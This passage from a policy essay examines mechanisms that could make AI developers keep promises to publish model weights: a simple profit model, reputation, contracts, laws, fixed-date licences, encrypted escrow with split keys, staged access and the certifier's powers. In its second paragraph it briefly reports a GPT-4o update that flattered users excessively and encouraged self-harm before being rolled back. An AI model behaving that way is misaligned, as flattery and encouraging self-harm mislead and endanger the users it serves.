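Publishing the weights removes the need for most of these methods. Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model, a claim that Arab 48 says is based on the company's own tests, not an independent judgement. In the same results, the model scored 76.4 on a programming test, against 85 for Kimi K3. Since 15 October, anyone with the equipment has been able to rerun such comparisons with their own questions and no filters, and to retrain the model to look for abilities that Meta missed. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* says that running open models at scale can take significant computing resources and expertise, but universities and rival companies have both.

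These checks are better than almost anything a certifier could do beforehand, but they come too late to affect the decision to release. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which was downloaded more than 3 million times a month and which OpenAI could not have recalled.

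## What makes a certificate lead to a release

A certifier can confirm that a release condition has been met without being able to make the developer publish the weights. In the spring of 2026, anyone could see that xAI had missed the date it gave for releasing Grok 3's weights, but that did not lead xAI to release them.

Whether a finding changes anything depends on what the developer would lose by ignoring it. Let V be the profit from keeping the weights private after the condition is met, C the cost to the developer if others establish that it broke its promise, and *q* the probability that they do. A developer that cares only about profit publishes when

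*q*C > V.

Suppose keeping a model private would earn $5 million a month for another year, so V is $60 million. If a broken promise costs the developer $50 million in lost trust (C), it keeps the weights private even when a certificate raises *q* to 1. If C is $100 million, it publishes once *q* exceeds 60%, so a certificate could change its decision. Contracts and laws can raise C, and some arrangements take the decision away from the developer.

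V also depends on the condition. Once an open model matches the withheld one, customers can go elsewhere, so the developer earns less from exclusivity. But exclusivity can still have some value after that income falls. The Manhattan Institute observes that leading American developers keep even their older models private, partly because they fear distillation, in which a competitor trains a smaller model to imitate a better one.

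### Reputation

A broken promise damages a developer's reputation most when people relied on it. A start-up that planned its product around the weights can move to another supplier and warn others. Most users have lost nothing they had paid for, and may forget the promise when the next model arrives. A dated public list of promises, certificates and releases would make broken promises harder to forget and would cost little to maintain.

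Reputational pressure also affects only developers that promise something. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that each developer decides whether to publish by its own judgement alone, with no shared standard. Within weeks of OpenAI testing and releasing gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. A developer that expects harsh criticism for missing a certified condition, while competitors that promise nothing face none, may decide to promise nothing too.

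### Contracts

A promise on a company's website is usually not a contract. In countries with English-style law, a contract generally requires each side to give something, and the public has given nothing. Someone who spent money in reasonable reliance on the promise might still have a claim, but wording like "in about 6 months" would be a weak basis for it. Regulators can pursue companies that mislead consumers, as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has done over broken privacy promises, but a developer could reply that it had stated an intention and then changed its mind.

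A developer could commit to releasing the weights after certification by signing a contract with a named party, such as a group of customers or a charity. The contract would name the certifier, set the number of days allowed between certificate and publication, and state the consequence of missing the deadline. If the developer breaks the contract, a court will usually award only money, and only for the loss of the party that sues. That loss may be tiny compared with the value of the weights to everyone else. The contract can fix a larger sum in advance, but American and English courts may refuse to enforce it if it amounts to a penalty.

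The KDE Free Qt Foundation has a stronger kind of contract. KDE, a project that makes free desktop software, depends on Qt, a commercial toolkit for building programs. Under agreements that began in 1998, the foundation may publish Qt under a permissive licence if Qt's owner stops releasing a free edition. The foundation already holds this right, so it does not have to sue for damages or persuade the owner to act. Qt has had several owners since 1998.

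#### The Microsoft–OpenAI panel

The best-known contract that relies on outside verification of an AI milestone is the agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI announced on 28 October 2025. Under it, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Previously, OpenAI's board alone decided whether the company had reached AGI.

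Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would have ended as soon as the panel verified AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would have ended then or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake and could have sued if OpenAI had ignored the process. When a developer makes a promise to the public, nobody has both that much money at stake and the ability to sue.

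Even so, the panel could not act until OpenAI declared AGI. If a release condition worked the same way, a developer could prevent verification by never claiming that the condition had been met. A user group or the certifier should therefore also be able to start the process.

The same agreement allowed OpenAI to publish open-weight models that met "requisite capability criteria" but did not require it to. The companies did not publish these criteria or name anyone to check them, and the panel's announced task was to verify claims of AGI.

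Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement in April 2026. Revenue sharing now runs through 2030 whatever OpenAI's technical progress, instead of ending when the panel makes its finding. *The “Safety” Cartel* (aicentral) also gives 2030 for revenue sharing, and 2032 for Microsoft's intellectual property rights. A date is much easier to verify than AGI, which has no agreed test. Because the open-weight criteria were never public, outsiders cannot tell whether they survived the revision or whether any model has met them.

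### Laws and legal bargains

A law could require publication whether or not the developer had promised it. In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) asks for a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Anthropic would have had to publish Fable's weights on the day the model launched, while models for research or internal use would be exempt. This rule would need little certification, because anyone can see whether a model is offered to the public. But it leaves no time to find out whether releasing the weights is safe, and a developer could avoid it by keeping its best models in-house.

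In the United States, compulsory publication might count as taking private property. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation for taking them. But it found no taking where a company had submitted data to get a pesticide approved, knowing that the government could disclose it. A developer that accepts a duty to publish in exchange for a benefit would therefore have a weaker claim than one simply ordered to publish, although the Court narrowed this reasoning in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015).

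The Manhattan Institute's October 2026 proposal, credited in its *New Policy Memo* to Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, is a bargain of this kind. It starts from a request by leading American developers for antitrust protection so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models by Chinese competitors. Under the proposal, a company that claimed the protection would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations.

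The schedule would give a certificate consequences that a voluntary promise lacks. A company that withheld a model after it had passed would break the terms of its protection and presumably lose that protection. The proposal acknowledges that each released model would have to be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and of little use to anyone trying to copy the company's best work. According to the proposal, such models exist, but the range is narrow.

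Much would depend on who evaluated the model. CAISI could do it with government access but under political pressure, while an auditor chosen by the company would have the same incentives as the auditors in Gujarat. The evaluator would have to judge whether a release was "capable" as well as safe, because otherwise a company could meet its schedule with a model so weak that it was certain to pass.

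The offer is attractive only if companies need the protection, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former antitrust officials doubt that they do. Jonathan Kanter, who formerly led the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, invited developers to bring him specific concerns. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging".

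Existing US guidance, issued in 2014, already tells companies that sharing technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to break antitrust law, as long as they leave out prices, output and plans. Agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases are riskier. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see them as competitors agreeing to restrict output, and that existing exemptions protect companies only in part. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. They might therefore accept a duty to publish in return for permission to slow down together, but see little reason to accept it for permission to share threat reports.

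Companies would also have no reason to accept the Manhattan Institute's terms if Congress gave them the protection without a duty to release. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security. The government's existing review of new models does not encourage companies to publish either, since it is voluntary and, as Tech Brew reports, covers only closed models.

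### Licences that open on a fixed date

Software companies can arrange for a later release to happen without any further decision. Under the Business Source License, which the database company MariaDB introduced, the owner publishes the source code at once. Anyone may read, copy and modify it, but using it in a live product may require the owner's permission. Each version has a change date, no more than four years after its publication. On that date, the licence automatically gives everyone the broader rights of an open-source licence the owner named at the start.

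HashiCorp adopted this licence in 2023 for Terraform, a widely used tool for managing computer infrastructure, with a change date four years after each release. That year, the software company Sentry introduced a similar licence that converts after two years. An owner can choose different terms for its next version but cannot cancel the conversion of a version it has already published.

This works because the users already have the code and need only permission. When a model is withheld, users don't have the weights, and a licence can't supply them. A developer could publish its weights under a licence of this type, but that would restrict only people who obey licences, and a criminal group would have the model on the first day.

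Encryption comes closer. A developer could publish an encrypted copy of the weights on the first day, with the fingerprint of the decrypted file, and release only a short key when the condition was met. Somebody would still have to release the key. In 1996, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner described a way around this, the time-lock puzzle, which hides a key behind a long calculation that extra computers cannot speed up. Faster processors could shorten the wait, so the date would be approximate. The method could work only when the condition is a delay, and nobody could stop the release if testers found a serious danger in the meantime.

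### Escrow

In escrow, an owner deposits an asset with a third party, which hands it over when a stated condition is met. Businesses use it for software they depend on, in case the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. The supplier, the customer and an escrow agent sign an agreement that typically works as follows.

1. The supplier deposits its source code with the agent and updates it with each new version. For an extra fee, the agent may check that the code is complete and can be turned into a working program.
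2. The customer notifies the agent that a release condition has occurred.
3. The agent forwards the notice to the supplier, which has a set period to object, often ten business days.
4. If the supplier does not object, the agent gives the customer the code. If it does, the agent waits for an arbitrator or a court to decide.

An escrow agent mostly checks that the parties have followed the procedure and rarely decides disputed facts, so an escrow for model weights would also need a certifier. The agreement could make the certificate binding on the agent, so that the developer could not delay publication with a routine objection. The agent would then check that the fingerprint of the deposited file matches the one in the certificate and publish the file.

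Weights would be much harder to hold safely than ordinary source code. A software customer who receives source code must keep it confidential, and a leak mainly harms the supplier, whereas a stolen copy of a leading model could be used against anyone. An escrow agent holding several such models would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. It would need security at least as good as the developer's, which few escrow companies have had reason to build.

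Splitting the decryption key reduces this risk. The agent stores only an encrypted copy, and the developer divides the key into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it. In the usual method, which Shamir published in 1979, the key is *a* in the curve *a* + *bx* + *cx*², where *b* and *c* are random and the arithmetic uses a finite set of numbers. Each holder receives one point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve, but two reveal nothing about the key.

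If each holder has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that thieves get at least three of the five shares is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single holder. Splitting the key also protects against holders who fail to act. If each has a 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to contribute when the certificate arrives, the release fails about 0.9% of the time instead of 10%. Both figures assume that the holders' risks are independent. Five holders in one country could all receive the same government order, so the shares should be spread across several countries. The developer also keeps its own copy of the weights, which split keys don't protect.

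Finally, an escrow needs a way to stop a release that has become unsafe. After the certifier signs but before publication, testers might discover that the model has a dangerous capability nobody had tested for. A waiting period of, say, 14 days would give people time to raise such a finding. If the developer alone could stop the release, the escrow would be as voluntary as the original promise, so a separate panel could hold that power instead. The panel's order would give reasons and lapse after 30 days unless renewed. The agreement would let the panel consider new evidence of danger but not reopen the choice of release condition.

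I know of no frontier developer that has placed weights in an escrow of this kind.

### Thinking Machines' staged path

A developer can also widen access in steps and learn from each one before taking the next. Thinking Machines describes this approach in its post explaining the release of Inkling. A model might first go to selected defenders, who use it through an interface to find and fix weaknesses. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it on the company's servers to build protective tools, and vetted researchers could inspect its internal workings. The public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights.

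The steps differ in how easily the developer can correct a mistake. It can cut off a defender's access or close a public interface, so granting either kind of access by mistake does relatively little harm. A certifier might therefore ask for only 50% confidence before monitored access but 90% before publishing the weights. Monitored access would also provide evidence before the irreversible decision to publish.

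Thinking Machines does not promise to reach the last step. It writes that the stages are not a fixed sequence that automatically ends in open weights, and that progress should depend on what it learns about the model and on society's defences. It also lists questions it has not answered:

- what evidence should justify moving to the next stage
- how uncertainty should affect the decision
- which changes in capability or accessibility should pause progress
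- how to measure whether defences are ready

The company plans a more detailed framework covering evaluations, access criteria and stop conditions. Until it sets those terms, a certifier can confirm which stage a model has reached but not whether it is due to move to the next. "Defences are ready" would need a measurable definition, such as the share of affected organisations that had installed a particular patch.

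### When certification becomes a veto

A certifier with power over a release can also block it indefinitely. Ben Brooks, a former head of public policy at the image-model company Stability AI, argues against indefinite delay in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). He notes that OpenAI and Meta were both citing uncertainty about new risks as a reason to keep their strongest models closed. There is always uncertainty at the frontier, so a rule that holds open models back until it is resolved would keep them permanently behind closed ones.

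Brooks argues that risk estimates should count for less when nobody can be confident in them. He cites the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which found that experts disagree about loss of control and that it is unclear whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Defence also doesn't depend on developers alone, since banks can block payments and DNA suppliers can screen orders. He would therefore permit powerful open models by default and restrict a model only when it poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce. He warns that otherwise businesses and public agencies will have to rent essential technology from a few companies.

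Özcan and colleagues start from the opposite default, that models should be opened only when there is credible evidence that their risks can be managed. They warn against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse so far as proof of safety, and against waiting for clear harm before acting.

Much of this dispute is about whether release is safe, which a certifier does not have to decide. Brooks also accepts some outside checking and, if necessary, would require developers to get third-party evaluations, share the findings with an institute such as CAISI or AISI, and document their release decision. A certifier that checked parity or a delay would be compatible with those requirements.

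His objection applies much more strongly to a clean-record condition, because the evidence may never be strong enough to meet the bar. If each search has a 10% chance of catching an incident, a certifier who starts out 50% sure of a clean record needs 21 independent searches that find nothing to become 90% sure. At one search per quarter, that takes more than five years, and the model would probably be obsolete by then.

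A wait that long lowers the bar for signing. If the model would have been worth publishing for twelve quarters, and a false certification does as much harm as nine quarters of needless waiting, the bar is 43%, and the certifier should sign at once. The bar returns to 90% only if a false certification does as much harm as 108 quarters, or 27 years, of needless waiting. People who fear that a released model could help cause a pandemic may well accept that figure, though Brooks would ask for evidence. If they are right, the developer should not have offered a clean-record condition that its monitoring could not support.

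#### Deadlines

A deadline keeps a certifier from blocking a release by doing nothing. But Khan's objection to OpenAI's blueprint, that a gate with a deadline is only as strong as the agency's capacity to meet it, also applies to a certifier. Much of the work can start early. NTIA recommended that the government encourage, and where it has the authority require, independent or government audits of certain closed models, because their abilities indicate what open models will be able to do later. A certifier that already had such an audit would have less to test when the condition came due.

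When the deadline passes, the next step should depend on the evidence the condition needs. A delay or successor condition can take effect automatically, since anyone can check it. A parity or clean-record case could pass to a second certifier with its own deadline, and then to a panel that must decide on the evidence available. If both certifiers and the panel had 30 days each, the longest wait would be 90 days.

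#### Burden of proof

Release terms should specify who has to prove what, and to what standard. Poor evidence keeps the weights private if the developer must prove that its record is clean, but leads to release if objectors must prove that it is not. A developer that prefers to keep its weights private therefore benefits from carrying the burden itself, because it can prevent release by providing little evidence. In that case, any failure to give the certifier the agreed access should count against the developer's claim that the condition is unmet, unless a separate safety hold is in force.

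Anthropic has proposed a law that would put the burden on the government when it wants to stop a model. thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, on the aim. The Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, supporting its request with an independent evaluator's assessment. thezvi considers the draft as a whole too weak, but having an evaluator supply evidence and a judge decide would also suit a dispute over whether to stop an escrowed release.

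#### Appeals

Both the developer and the people waiting for the weights need a right of appeal. They must challenge a certificate during the waiting period before publication, but can challenge a refusal at any time. Appeals about measurement should go to a team that can rerun the test, as with the back-checks in Gujarat, and a court can hear claims that the certifier ignored the agreed terms.

An appeal body also has to be independent of competitors. aicentral notes that a company helping to set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model clears it. A company that sells access to a closed model would gain if a rival's free model failed, so companies should not sit on panels that judge each other's releases, even if they cooperate on security.

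#### Expiry

Certificates and refusals should expire on different terms. A parity certificate can stay valid because neither the withheld weights nor the open model that matched them will change, but the certifier must withdraw it if the test proves faulty. A new incident could happen the day after a clean-record certificate is issued, so that certificate might last only as long as the waiting period before publication. A refusal should lapse after three months unless the certifier renews it, giving its reasons and the evidence that would change its decision.

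The thresholds also need review dates. In comments on a Californian policy report, LawAI, a legal research institute, predicts that any threshold for special obligations will eventually cover models that no longer need attention, miss some that do, or both. It expects legislators to leave out ways of updating the rules unless someone pushes for them, and notes that the final draft of SB 1047, an earlier Californian AI safety bill, largely lacked them. A release agreement could require a yearly review and keep the old terms in force if the parties can't agree on new ones, so that neither side can escape the promise by refusing to negotiate.
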